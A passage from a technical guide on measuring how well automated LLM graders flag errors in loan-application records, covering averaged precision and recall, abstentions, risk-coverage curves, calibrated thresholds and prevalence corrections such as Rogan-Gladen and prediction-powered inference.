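Such a table is usually summarised with one of three averages. A micro average adds up the counts across labels before calculating the scores, so every flag has equal weight in precision. A macro average is the plain mean of the three labels' scores. A weighted average uses the same scores but weights each by the number of records that truly have the label.

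| Average | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | 1,848 / 2,400 = 0.77 | 1,848 / 2,060 = 0.90 |
| Macro | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Weighted | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The weighted precision of 0.90 hides almost all of the trouble with "misapplied policy". The label is truly present in only 40 records, so it gets a weight of 2%, even though it produces 380 of the 552 false alarms. The micro average shows those false alarms but not that half of the misapplied policies go undetected. (Weighted recall always equals micro recall, because multiplying each label's recall by its number of true cases gives back the number of errors found.)

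The macro average is most sensitive to the weak label, but it can be unstable when a label is rare. If the audit contains only four true cases of a label, finding one more of them raises that label's recall by 25 points and the macro average recall of three labels by more than eight. Precision is undefined for a label that the grader never assigns, and some software enters a zero, which lowers the average. Collot and colleagues add that macro F1 still changes with prevalence because each label's F1 does.

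Averages also depend on which faults the evaluator put in the test. The rule-based checker in Ghafouri's study found 71% of the planted faults, including every fault of five kinds but none of the 60 wrong clinical codes. Without the wrong codes, it would have found 83%. The results for each kind of fault are more useful because they show that codes need another check. A majority of the model judges caught all 60 wrong codes, but only 35% of the clinical values that an agent had misreported, compared with 70% for the checker.

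Macro recall is a suitable single average when each kind of error matters equally, while micro precision describes the workload of a person who reads every flag. Neither can replace the separate figures. In *PROBE*, the judge's overall precision was 24%, but its precision on one of the four policies was 0%.

### Records with several labels

The loan record could contain both a calculation error and an unsupported claim. When a record can have several labels, an evaluator should treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question with its own two-by-two table. If the instructions instead require exactly one label per record, as with the four categories of proof, each mistake is a false positive for one label and a false negative for another, so micro precision, micro recall and accuracy are equal.

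The audit has to allow for overlap between labels. Auditors who read records flagged for calculation errors may also notice unsupported claims, but those records are not a random sample of all records, since models that add wrongly may also invent facts more often. One solution is to group records by their combination of flags, which gives eight groups for three labels, and to sample each group at a known rate. The legal-search evaluation that Webber studied did this with documents, grouping them by which teams had retrieved them. Auditors then check all three labels on each record they read, and each record is weighted according to its group's sampling rate.

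Some labels apply only to records that pass an earlier check. For example, "The cited page does not support the claim" can apply only to a record that cites a page. Records without a citation belong under "no source cited". They should not count as correct passes for this label, because they would raise its specificity without testing whether the grader can judge support.

The earlier check can also make mistakes. Suppose 90 records cite a page that doesn't support the claim. A program fails to recognise the page reference in 30 of them and labels them "no source cited". A model judge then receives the other 60 and finds the fault in 48. The judge's recall is 48 / 60, or 0.80, but the whole grader's recall for this label is 48 / 90, or 0.53. A developer can use the first figure when improving the judge, and the bank can use the second to estimate what share of these faults the grader will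 label correctly.

Published results often give only the first kind. Ghafouri reports a macro F1 of 0.76 for naming the type of fault, but calculates it only for the faults that judges detected, so an undetected fault cannot lower the score. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) comes closer to the second kind. It used an automated pipeline to search 19,405 papers for decision-tree models that rely on legally regulated data. A reviewer who could not see the pipeline's labels audited a sample of 1,000 papers, step by step. Based on the combined results of the steps, the study multiplied its final counts by 0.415, which reduced the number of reported cases by more than half.

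### A model report for one label

The table below reports the loan grader's results for "unsupported claim". A grader with three labels needs three such tables, since the definition, sample and human agreement can differ between labels.

The row on human agreement assumes that two auditors independently labelled 100 of the audited records, 40 flagged and 60 passed, and agreed on 92, for a kappa of 0.82. About a third of those records contain an error, compared with 8.4% of all records, so kappa would probably be lower on a random sample. This row matters because human auditors can often disagree, as in *Dear Algo*, where only 118 of the 300 audited pairs received unanimous human labels.

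| Item | Loan grader, "unsupported claim" |
|---|---|
| Label definition | At least one claim lacks support in the applicant's documents. Written instructions state when an inference counts as support |
| Unit | One record |
| Positive class | Error present |
| Grader and material | Versions of the rules, judge and prompt; the models that wrote the records; dates |
| Eligible records | 9,800 with a usable yes or no: 800 flagged and 9,000 passed |
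| Sampling design | Random samples of 200 flagged and 300 passed records; weights 4 and 30; auditors could not see the grader's label |
| Grouping | One record per application, so no adjustment |
| Raw audit counts | Flagged: 160 with the error, 40 without. Passed: 6 with the error, 294 without |
| Precision | 0.80 (95% interval 0.74 to 0.85) |
| Recall | 0.78 (about 0.62 to 0.89), based on 6 misses found |
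| Specificity | 0.98 |
| Prevalence | 8.4% (roughly 7% to 11%); precision would be about 0.47 at 2% |
| Abstentions | Number of records without a usable decision, by reason, in addition to the 9,800 |
| Human agreement on this label | 100 records: both auditors found the error in 29, neither in 63, only one in 8; kappa 0.82 |

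## How should a grader's abstentions be counted?

The loan grader's report covers the 9,800 records on which it returned a usable yes or no, with "error present" again as the positive class. Suppose the bank had submitted 10,000 records and the grader abstained on the other 200. Auditors read a random 100 of those and find an unsupported claim in 40. Scaling up as before gives about 80 errors among the 200 abstentions. The error rate is therefore about 40% among abstentions, compared with 8.4% among the records the grader decided, so leaving out the abstentions removes records where errors are more common.

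### Four reasons for having no decision

Graders fail to reach a decision for different reasons, and each calls for a different response:

| Event | Example with a loan record | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The record cannot be parsed | The output breaks off before the verdict | Ask the model for a new record, and count a format failure against that model |
| Evidence is missing | The bank statement did not load | Find the document and grade again |
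| The judge is unsure | The payslips describe the applicant as "staff" | Send the record to a stronger judge or a person |
| The grader fails | The call to the judge times out | Run the grader again |

Missing evidence is easy to confuse with an unsupported claim. If the file is complete and no document mentions the type of contract, "permanent" is unsupported and the grader should flag it. If the employment contract failed to load, the grader lacks the evidence to judge the claim and should abstain.

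VERA, the grader of software-security records, merges some of these events. Its "minor errors" outcome covers both code missing from the excerpt and pointer relationships it could not confirm, so the results don't distinguish missing evidence from doubt. Records it cannot parse get a separate outcome, "incomplete record". Hu and colleagues found that 25.4% of Nemotron's attempts ended this way, compared with at most 2.8% for the other five models.

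The error rates for each stage exclude Nemotron's incomplete records. Of the remaining records, only 11% had gaps in the trace, the lowest share of the six models. If every incomplete record counted as a failure, Nemotron's figure would be about 34%, roughly the same as the worst of the other models. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the 11% would not know that it covers three-quarters of the model's attempts.

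VERA's evaluation leaves out one kind of non-decision but penalises another, warnings about planted errors. In the tests with planted errors, a stage gets credit only for reporting a failure, so a warning counts as a miss.

### Three recall figures for the same grader

The loan grader's recall depends on what happens to its 200 abstentions:

| Treatment of the abstentions | Calculation | Recall |
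|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 640 / 820 | 0.78 |
| Count their 80 errors as misses | 640 / 900 | 0.71 |
| Send them to an auditor who decides correctly | (640 + 80) / 900 | 0.80 |

The first figure measures how well the grader does when it doesn't abstain. Developers can use it to study the grader's mistakes, but it is poorly suited to comparing two graders, because each would be scored on a different set of records.

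The second figure is the share of all errors that the grader finds by itself. It is the right one to report if nobody reads the abstentions, for example because the software treats a timed-out call as "no error found".

The third describes the grader and the auditor together, and it requires the bank to carry out 200 human reviews. It also assumes a perfect auditor. If the auditor caught only 90% of the errors, the combined recall would be 0.79.

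Giving abstentions their own column lets readers calculate all three:

| Reference label | Flagged | Passed | Abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | 640 | 180 | 80 | 900 |
| No unsupported claim | 160 | 8,820 | 120 | 9,100 |
| Total | 800 | 9,000 | 200 | 10,000 |

The table also shows that the grader decided 98.7% of the clean records but only 91% of those with an error. The 80 is an estimate from 100 audited records, with a 95% interval of about 62 to 100. This uncertainty matters little here because the second recall figure stays between 0.70 and 0.73 across that interval.

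### Inconclusive results in medical testing

Medical researchers face the same choice when a scan is unreadable. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* advises against excluding such patients, because the rest may be mostly clear-cut cases. It recommends a separate category for indeterminate results and a conservative rule called "intention to diagnose", which counts them as false negatives in patients who have the condition and as false positives in those who don't.

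*Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* applies the rule to ChatGPT's classification of 300 growths near the uterus, 155 of them malignant. The main analysis counts every inconclusive answer as a misclassification, and a second analysis excludes them. Publishing both shows how much the result depends on this choice.

Intention to diagnose gives the loan grader a recall of 0.71, the same as counting abstentions as misses. It also lowers specificity from 0.98 to 0.97, because it counts the 120 clean records on which the grader abstained as false positives. A grader therefore cannot raise its recall or specificity by abstaining.

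The rule works less well for precision. It would give 640 / 920, or 0.70, but the bank's reviewers never received those 120 extra false alarms. Of the 800 flags they received, 640 were right, which is a precision of 0.80. Precision should therefore be calculated from actual flags and reported with the abstention rate.

It may be better to count a grader's technical failures separately from its other abstentions. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, describes a proposal to keep valid inconclusive results in the main table and put invalid results and missing values in another. A judge's doubt about "staff" would be a valid inconclusive result, while a timeout would be invalid. The second table should still show how many of its records contain errors, since timeouts may be more common on long, complicated applications. The review also describes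 a three-by-three table for cases in which the reference test is inconclusive too, which would suit records that the auditors could not settle.

### Coverage and selective risk

Many judges return a confidence score, and a developer can set the level below which they abstain. Two quantities describe the result:

coverage = records decided / all records

selective risk = wrong decisions / records decided

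The loan grader's coverage is 98%, and its selective risk is 340 / 9,800, or 3.5%. Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers both. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The table below shows four points on such a curve for an invented judge and 1,000 records:

| Minimum confidence | Records decided | Wrong decisions | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong decisions as a share of all records |
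|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 5 | 50% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.85 | 800 | 20 | 80% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.70 | 950 | 50 | 95% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| None | 1,000 | 70 | 100% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. These figures are easier to use because a team usually knows roughly how many records its auditors can review.

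*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that a single confident mistake can influence the area too much. If the judge's most confident decision were wrong, selective risk would start at 100%, even though the mistake affects one record in 1,000. The paper recommends the quantity in the last column, the share of all records that receive a wrong decision without warning.

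Both measures share accuracy's weakness with rare labels, so a risk-coverage curve for a rare label needs precision and recall alongside it.

### Choosing a threshold that guarantees agreement

A threshold may look good on a calibration set by chance. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give a method that accounts for this. The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people on the accepted items, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%. The method then tests thresholds from the strictest downwards.

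At each threshold it counts the accepted items in the calibration set, n, and the disagreements with people among them, k. It then finds the highest true disagreement rate r that is still reasonably compatible with so few disagreements, which is the largest r for which:

P(Binomial(n, r) ≤ k) ≥ 0.10

The method stops when this upper bound passes 10% and uses the last threshold that met the target. Here is an example with 400 labelled records:

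| Minimum confidence | Accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Target met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 7.8% | Yes |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% | Yes |
| 0.80 | 300 | 27 | 9.0% | 11.5% | No |

The method chooses 0.90 and accepts half the records. Someone who looked only at the observed rate would choose 0.80 and be much more likely to miss the target.

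Items that the first judge does not accept go to a stronger judge with its own threshold, and the system abstains if the last judge is also unsure. Jung and colleagues tested this on choosing the better of two answers. On chatbot conversations, with a target of 85%, a chain of three models decided 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4, the strongest of the three, made fewer than a fifth of the decisions. GPT-4 alone, with a threshold based on the observed rate, decided a similar share of cases (61%) but met the target in only 54% of splits. These models are old, and newer judges may well decide more cases, but their thresholds will still need a margin.

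The guarantee covers only average agreement on accepted items. For a rare label, it can be almost useless, because a program that passed every loan record would meet a 90% target. To guarantee precision, the bank should calibrate only on flagged records, where every disagreement is a false alarm.

The calibration items must also be a random sample of the kind of material the judge will grade. Jung and colleagues tried a modest departure by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. Coverage fell slightly, and the method still met its targets more than 90% of the time. A new lending policy or a new type of document could be a larger departure. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026), which describes a similar system, suggests monitoring the thresholds on recent data and recalibrating when they drift.

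Confidence should also rise with agreement, but it may not. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges choose the best of several answers. The method is meant to meet its target in 90% of splits, but a single threshold did so in only 82% with five answers and 50% with 20. Shortlisting the answers first raised the success rate back above 90%.

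Li and colleagues blame the weaker link between confidence and agreement. In theory, a weaker link should reduce coverage without breaking the guarantee, because testing fixed thresholds in order accepts a bad one at most 10% of the time. Their test halves were as small as their calibration halves, which adds some failures by chance, but probably not enough to explain a 50% failure rate. A team should therefore check the promised agreement on fresh labelled records before relying on it.

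A second attempt can also use more evidence instead of a stronger judge. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a system in which a judge that is unsure whether a factual answer is correct searches the web and tries again, abstaining only if it is still unsure. With a 20% limit on wrong verdicts, this raised one judge's coverage on a set of search questions from 7% to 82%. However, the search made the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases.

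The guarantee behind that error limit applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main results come from searching many pairs for the best coverage. Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for the search. The reference labels in the main results come from a small model that compared each answer with a key, so the limit does not guarantee agreement with people.

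### Do graders abstain on the hard cases?

Sending abstentions to people makes most sense if the grader would have been wrong in those cases. Some systems try to identify such cases by collecting several verdicts and abstaining when they differ. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) audited this approach in *VSTRESS*, accepting a decision only if at least four of five verdicts agreed.

In a simulation where each verdict was wrong 35% of the time, independently of the others, the system decided 49% of items and was right on 89% of those. When all five verdicts shared the same errors, they always agreed, so the system never abstained and was right only 66% of the time. Real verifiers showed a similar pattern. Those whose errors overlapped little decided 59% of items and were right on 92% of those, while repeated calls with a common source of error decided 90% and were right on 75% of those. A low abstention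 rate can therefore be a sign that the repeated calls add no information.

*VSTRESS* also compares verdicts with outside labels, using 128 items from each of four groups:

| Group | Agreement | Review time per item |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, large majority | 0.948 | 2.2 minutes |
| Accepted, small majority | 0.872 | 2.7 minutes |
| Abstained | 0.812 | 3.1 minutes |
| Verifier failed | 0.768 | 3.4 minutes |

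This is the expected order, but the figures are weak evidence of agreement with people. The labels came from "independent human adjudication or a separately implemented oracle", with no breakdown between the two, and the paper's ethics statement reports no human subjects, though the researchers might still have labelled items themselves. None of the four agreement figures corresponds to a whole number of items out of 128, so they cannot be simple shares of each group. It is also unclear what agreement means when a verifier returns no verdict.

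Jung and colleagues have better evidence, with three to five people judging each case. On average, 90% of the people chose the majority answer on cases the system decided, compared with 82% on cases where it abstained. The system tended to abstain where people disagreed more. That supports human review, but it also means that a single auditor's decision on an abstained case is less reliable than usual.

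### Why each label needs its own abstention rate

A grader can appear to improve by declining a difficult label. The loan grader's weakest label was "misapplied policy", which 40 of the 9,800 records truly have. Suppose a developer now tells the grader to abstain on this label unless it is very confident:

| "Misapplied policy" | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Records flagged | 400 | 10 |
| Flags that are right | 20 | 8 |
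| Abstentions | 0 | 990 |
| Misapplied policies among the abstentions | 0 | 30 |
| Precision | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Recall, abstentions dropped | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Recall, abstentions counted as misses | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Dropping abstentions raises both precision and recall to 0.80, although the grader now finds 8 misapplied policies instead of 20. The overall abstention rate would hardly show this change. If the grader decides every record for its other two labels, it abstains on only 3.4% of all decisions, but those abstentions include three-quarters of the misapplied policies.

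The change may still be sensible. Auditors who read the 990 abstentions could find the other 30, and reviewers would no longer face 380 false alarms. VERA makes a similar trade when it gives only a warning about operations it cannot verify.

Coverage can vary just as much between kinds of material, so an average across them can be misleading. Badshah and colleagues' system decided 91% of the cases in one set of trivia questions and 14% in a set that requires combining several facts, with the same judge, model under test and 20% limit on wrong verdicts.

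## Can an overall score be corrected for the grader's errors?

The loan grader's flagged share of 8.2% is close to the true rate of 8.4% only because its false alarms nearly cancel its misses. ("Error present" is the positive class here unless stated otherwise.)

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a model judge checks whether the items that other models recommend exist in a catalogue. Compared with human labels, the judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but these 24 errors changed the measured rate by only four percentage points.

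Such cancellation depends on how common errors are. If the loan grader's recall stays at 0.78 and its specificity at 0.982, it flags these shares of records:

| True error rate | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.2% |
| 2% | 3.3% |
| 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 8.4% | 8.2% |
| 20% | 17.0% |

The flagged share is too high when the true share is below 7.5%, because false alarms then outnumber misses, and too low when the true share is above 7.5%. The true share in the first batch happened to be close to 7.5%.

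### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for screening tests in 1978. It starts from the two ways in which a record can get a flag:

flagged share = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For the loan grader, the corrected rate is (0.0816 + 0.9822 − 1) / (0.7805 + 0.9822 − 1), or 0.084. The formula had to return the right answer here, because the recall and specificity came from the same table as the true rate. It is more useful for a batch that nobody has audited. If the grader flags 331 of next month's 10,000 records, the corrected rate is (0.0331 − 0.0178) / 0.7627, or 2.0%, compared with a raw 3.3%.

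The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags clean and faulty records at the same rate. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator.

The corrected rate can be unreliable for rare labels even when J is respectable. The grader applies the "misapplied policy" label to 4.1% of records, but the true rate is 0.4%. Its recall on this label is 0.50 and its specificity is 0.961. If an audit estimated the specificity at 0.97, the corrected rate would be 2.3%, and if it estimated 0.955, the corrected rate would be negative. Few audits can measure specificity precisely enough to avoid errors of this size.

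Negative corrected rates occur in practice. For one film catalogue, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated the judge's specificity from only three labelled items that were missing from the catalogue. Three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

The correction also fails when a grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with a transaction agent in which the automated grader found no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. When the flagged share is zero, the numerator is zero or negative regardless of recall, so the formula recovers none of the 23.

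### Adding the uncertainty from both sets of data

A corrected rate depends on two samples: the records that the grader labelled and the smaller calibration set that people labelled too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes the uncertainty from both. Let F be the flagged share among n records, T the corrected rate, R the recall, measured on m1 records that have the label, and S the specificity, measured on m0 records that lack it. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

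[F(1 − F)/n + (1 − T)² × S(1 − S)/m0 + T² × R(1 − R)/m1] / (R + S − 1)²

Grading more records shrinks only the first term, so reducing the other two requires more human labels. The published interval adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes it more reliable in small samples. In simulations with 1,000 graded and 200 human-labelled items, this interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. An ordinary interval around the raw score almost never did, except where the grader's two kinds of mistake cancelled out.

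Lee and colleagues give an example in which "correct" is the positive class and the judge has a recall of 0.9, has a specificity of 0.7, and accepts 30% of answers. They say that an interval shorter than 0.1 needs about 200 calibration items. This is an unusually easy case. A judge with a specificity of 0.7 would accept 30% of answers even if every one were wrong, so the corrected accuracy is zero, and the lower half of the interval is cut off because accuracy can't be negative. Their formula still gives a length of about 0.13 for 200 evenly split calibration items. If the judge accepted half the answers instead, the length would be about 0.21 with 200 items, and reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 900.

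An even split is rarely the best one. When recall and specificity are both high, Lee and colleagues recommend approximately:

m0 / m1 = (1/F − 1) × √[(1 − S) / (1 − R)]

They suggest starting with about ten items of each kind to get rough values for R and S. For the loan grader, the rule gives about three clean records for every faulty one. But the bank can't tell which records are faulty until people read them. At an error rate of 8.4%, auditors would have to read about 1,200 random records to find 100 with an unsupported claim.

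### Prediction-powered inference

If people can label a random sample of the new batch itself, there is a simpler correction. Prediction-powered inference measures how far the grader's rate differs from the human rate on that sample, and removes the difference from the grader's rate on the whole batch:

corrected rate = grader's rate on the batch − (grader's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

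Suppose auditors read 500 of next month's 10,000 records and find errors in 11 (2.2%), while the grader flags 17 of the same 500 (3.4%). The grader's rate is 1.2 points too high on the sample, so subtracting 1.2 points from its 3.3% rate on the full batch gives a corrected estimate of 2.1%.

This method can be more precise than labelling alone because the grader and the auditor agree on most records, so most differences are zero and only the disagreements add noise. It also avoids dividing by J.

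A refinement called PPI++ chooses how much to rely on the grader:

corrected rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on the batch − grader's rate on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the grader. The best λ depends on how closely the grader's labels track the human ones.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect, and that a well-tuned PPI++ does at least as well as any standard estimator for yes-or-no labels. Their formulas give the following for the loan grader at an error rate of 8.4%, with 500 random human labels and a batch so large that its own sampling error is negligible:

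| Method | 95% margin of error | Labels people alone would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±2.4 points | 500 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±2.0 points | about 730 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.6 points | about 1,100 |
| PPI++ | ±1.5 points | about 1,230 |

Weak judges help much less. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two models' answers. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had a J of only 0.14 to 0.46, and 10% of the votes (41 to 49) served as the calibration set. The 90% intervals had average widths of 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan-Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++ and its equivalents. An ordinary interval from the calibration votes alone would be about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the judges appear to have added nothing.

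### Reusing old labels on new data

Chen and colleagues assume that the human-labelled items are a random sample of the data under study, and they leave changes in the data to future work. Lee and colleagues study the case where the calibration set is older than the data, and they rank the methods differently. They argue that Rogan-Gladen stays unbiased where the alternatives do not.

The loan example shows why. Suppose the bank has human labels only from the first batch, where 8.4% of records contain an unsupported claim, and the true rate in the new batch is 2%. If the grader's recall and specificity have not changed, the methods give:

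| Method, using only the old labels | Estimate for the new batch |
|---|---|
| Assume the old human rate still holds | 8.4% |
| Adjust by the old difference between grader and people | 3.5% |
| Apply the old error rates among flagged and passed records | 4.6% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.0% |

The second row uses prediction-powered inference with an outdated sample. In the first batch the grader's rate was 0.2 points too low, so the method adds 0.2 points to a rate that is now 1.3 points too high. The third row fails because precision changes with prevalence.

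The claim covers cases where the share of records that truly have the label differs between the calibration set and the new data, but the grader's probability of flagging a faulty record and its probability of flagging a clean one both stay the same. The simulation by Lee and colleagues assumes this, varying only the true accuracy of the calibration set. They justify the assumption by saying that evaluators commonly use the same judge and prompt for both sets, but acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt could change a judge's error rates.

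A grader's error rates can change when it grades a different model, even if the grader itself stays the same. For example, the stronger loan model discussed earlier might make subtler errors, lowering the grader's recall from 0.78 to 0.20. If that model's true error rate were 2%, the grader would flag 2.1% of its records, which is nearly right. Correcting that figure with the old recall and specificity would give an estimate of 0.5%, a quarter of the true rate.

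### When the grader treats two models differently

The size of this mistake follows from the formula. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, writes it as:

error in the corrected rate = [change in recall × true rate + change in false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)] / old J

In the example, the change in recall is −0.58, so the error is −0.58 × 0.02 / 0.76, or −1.5 points.

Li tested whether the problem arises with real software by comparing 20 pairs of coding-agent versions on 250 tasks, with "task solved" as the positive class and software tests as the reference. Three model judges read the agents' code changes. In 32 of the 60 judge-pair combinations, Li detected a distortion caused by differences in the judge's error rates between the two versions. Reusing the old version's calibration raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Some of that increase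 may be noise, because the correction also magnifies sampling error in the calibration rates, but a team relying on the corrected figure would be wrong either way.

The judges also accepted more failed code changes from more capable agents. This fits Zhou, Xu and colleagues' earlier finding that judges miss more of the errors in stronger models' answers. It is a problem for release decisions because a new version is usually meant to be more capable than the last.

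Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a case in which the correction strengthened a false conclusion. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Method | Biology (true difference +4.8) | Mathematics (true difference +0.3) |
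|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, one calibration set for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, a separate set for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, a separate set for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Using one calibration set for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Using separate sets removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the difference.

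Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before trusting a shared calibration. In biology, these figures would have given a clear warning. In mathematics they looked acceptable, because the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still made one of two nearly equal models look clearly better. These figures can therefore show that models should not share a calibration set, but acceptable values are not enough to justify sharing one.

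Switching formulas doesn't avoid the problem. Fiedler shows that PPI++ with calibration labels from another model is unbiased only when λ = 1/J, which makes it equivalent to Rogan-Gladen. The two sides of the disagreement therefore assume different calibration labels. Prediction-powered inference is the better choice when each model has fresh random labels. With old labels, Rogan-Gladen can correct for a change in the model's error rate, but no method can detect from those labels alone whether the grader has started to make different mistakes.

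A team can test for that with a few new human labels per model. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes comparing calibrated scores with reference labels on a small sample from each model, then recalibrating or withholding the score if the average difference isn't close to zero. In its test, the calibration held for three variants of a chatbot, but the calibrated scores overrated a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31. The unhelpful chatbot was easy to catch, and the reference labels came from GPT-5 rather than people. For the bank, 500 random records from the stronger model would contain only about ten errors, too few to measure recall well. The same labels would give a direct estimate of the error rate to within about 1.2 percentage points, which may be a better use of them.

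### Correcting a difference between two prompts

A grader's errors can also vary with the prompt the graded model received. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about invented cities, films and scientists. Crayton used a neutral follow-up to ask the model to reconsider its answer, and a pressure prompt to insist that the thing existed and demand a direct answer. A hybrid of rules and a model judge then flagged unsupported claims.

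For each prompt, the error in the measured rate is:

false-positive rate × (1 − true rate) − miss rate × true rate

The error in a comparison is the difference between these two quantities. Even when recall and specificity are equal, the quantities can differ if the true rates do.

On 300 matched cases, the hybrid put the difference between the two prompts at 0.113. The study's primary rater put it at 0.070. Crayton then applied a separate Rogan-Gladen correction to each prompt, using 48 labelled responses for each:

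| | Hybrid | Corrected | Primary rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure prompt | 0.510 | 0.403 | 0.470 |
| Neutral prompt | 0.397 | 0.372 | 0.400 |
| Difference | 0.113 | 0.032 | 0.070 |

Crayton describes the corrected difference as near the primary rater's, but it is only slightly closer than the raw difference, at 0.038 too low rather than 0.043 too high. For the neutral prompt, where the hybrid was almost exactly right, the correction moved the rate away from the primary rater's. The 95% interval for the corrected difference runs from −0.146 to 0.197, so it doesn't show which prompt produced more unsupported claims. Crayton therefore declines to use the corrected difference as a result and recommends labelling the matched cases directly where possible.

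The primary rater was a language model, Mistral Large 3. A second model's labels for the same cases gave a difference of 0.107, much closer to the hybrid's original figure. Without human labels, the experiment can't show whether the correction made the estimate more accurate.

### When does a grader save human labels?

Every correction here needs people to label some records, and the bank could instead use those labels to estimate the error rate directly, without the grader. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* compares the two options by dividing the number of labels needed for a simple random audit by the number needed to calibrate a grader for the Rogan-Gladen correction, for an equally precise estimate. A ratio above 1 means that using the grader takes fewer human labels.

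In the study, eight models checked one another's answers on two multiple-choice benchmarks, with "correct" as the positive class. Only 6 of 56 pairings had a ratio above 1 on MMLU-Pro, and none did on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. The highest ratio was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 checking Llama-3.1-8B. When Claude Sonnet 5 checked GPT-5.5, the ratio was 0.25, so calibrating the verifier would take four times as many labels as auditing at random.

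Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of those checks. A verifier that accepted every answer would have been right in about 81%, because GPT-5.5 answered that share of the questions correctly. The correction depends on how much more often a verifier accepts right answers than wrong ones.

Even these ratios are optimistic. They assume that the evaluator can label the ideal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, and they leave out the work of finding those answers. The loan grader's ratio would be 1.84 on the same assumptions, but it falls to 1.47 with randomly chosen records, as in the table of methods above. The ratios also leave out the cost of running the verifier. When the study included that cost, the most favourable of the six pairings saved money only if a human label cost more than $0.09, and the least favourable only if it cost more than $21.55.

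Lee and colleagues similarly found that if a judge's recall and specificity are equal and half the answers are correct, both must exceed about 85% before a Rogan-Gladen correction beats human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier set. PPI++ can give a weak grader little weight, so it may save human labels in some cases where Rogan-Gladen cannot, but the savings will then be small.

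Adding a judge helps even less when comparing two versions of the same system. The versions succeed and fail on many of the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the few where they differ. Li estimates that with 80 human-labelled tasks, a judge would narrow the interval by only 5%.

### The labels stay the same

If the conditions hold, the correction can give the bank an accurate error rate for next month's batch, 2.0% instead of 3.3%. But about 175 of the 331 flags are still false alarms, and the grader still passed about 44 records with an unsupported claim. The formula uses only the number of flags, so it would return the same 2.0% for any other 331 flagged records.

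## When is a grader good enough to replace human audit?

Before the bank uses individual labels without human review, it needs evidence that the grader's label on a record is an adequate substitute for an auditor's. Two statistical tests compare a model judge with a group of people and produce a yes-or-no result. Neither accounts for the consequences of a particular mistake, so the bank must also set minimum precision and recall for each label, with "error present" as the positive class.

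### Leaving out one auditor at a time

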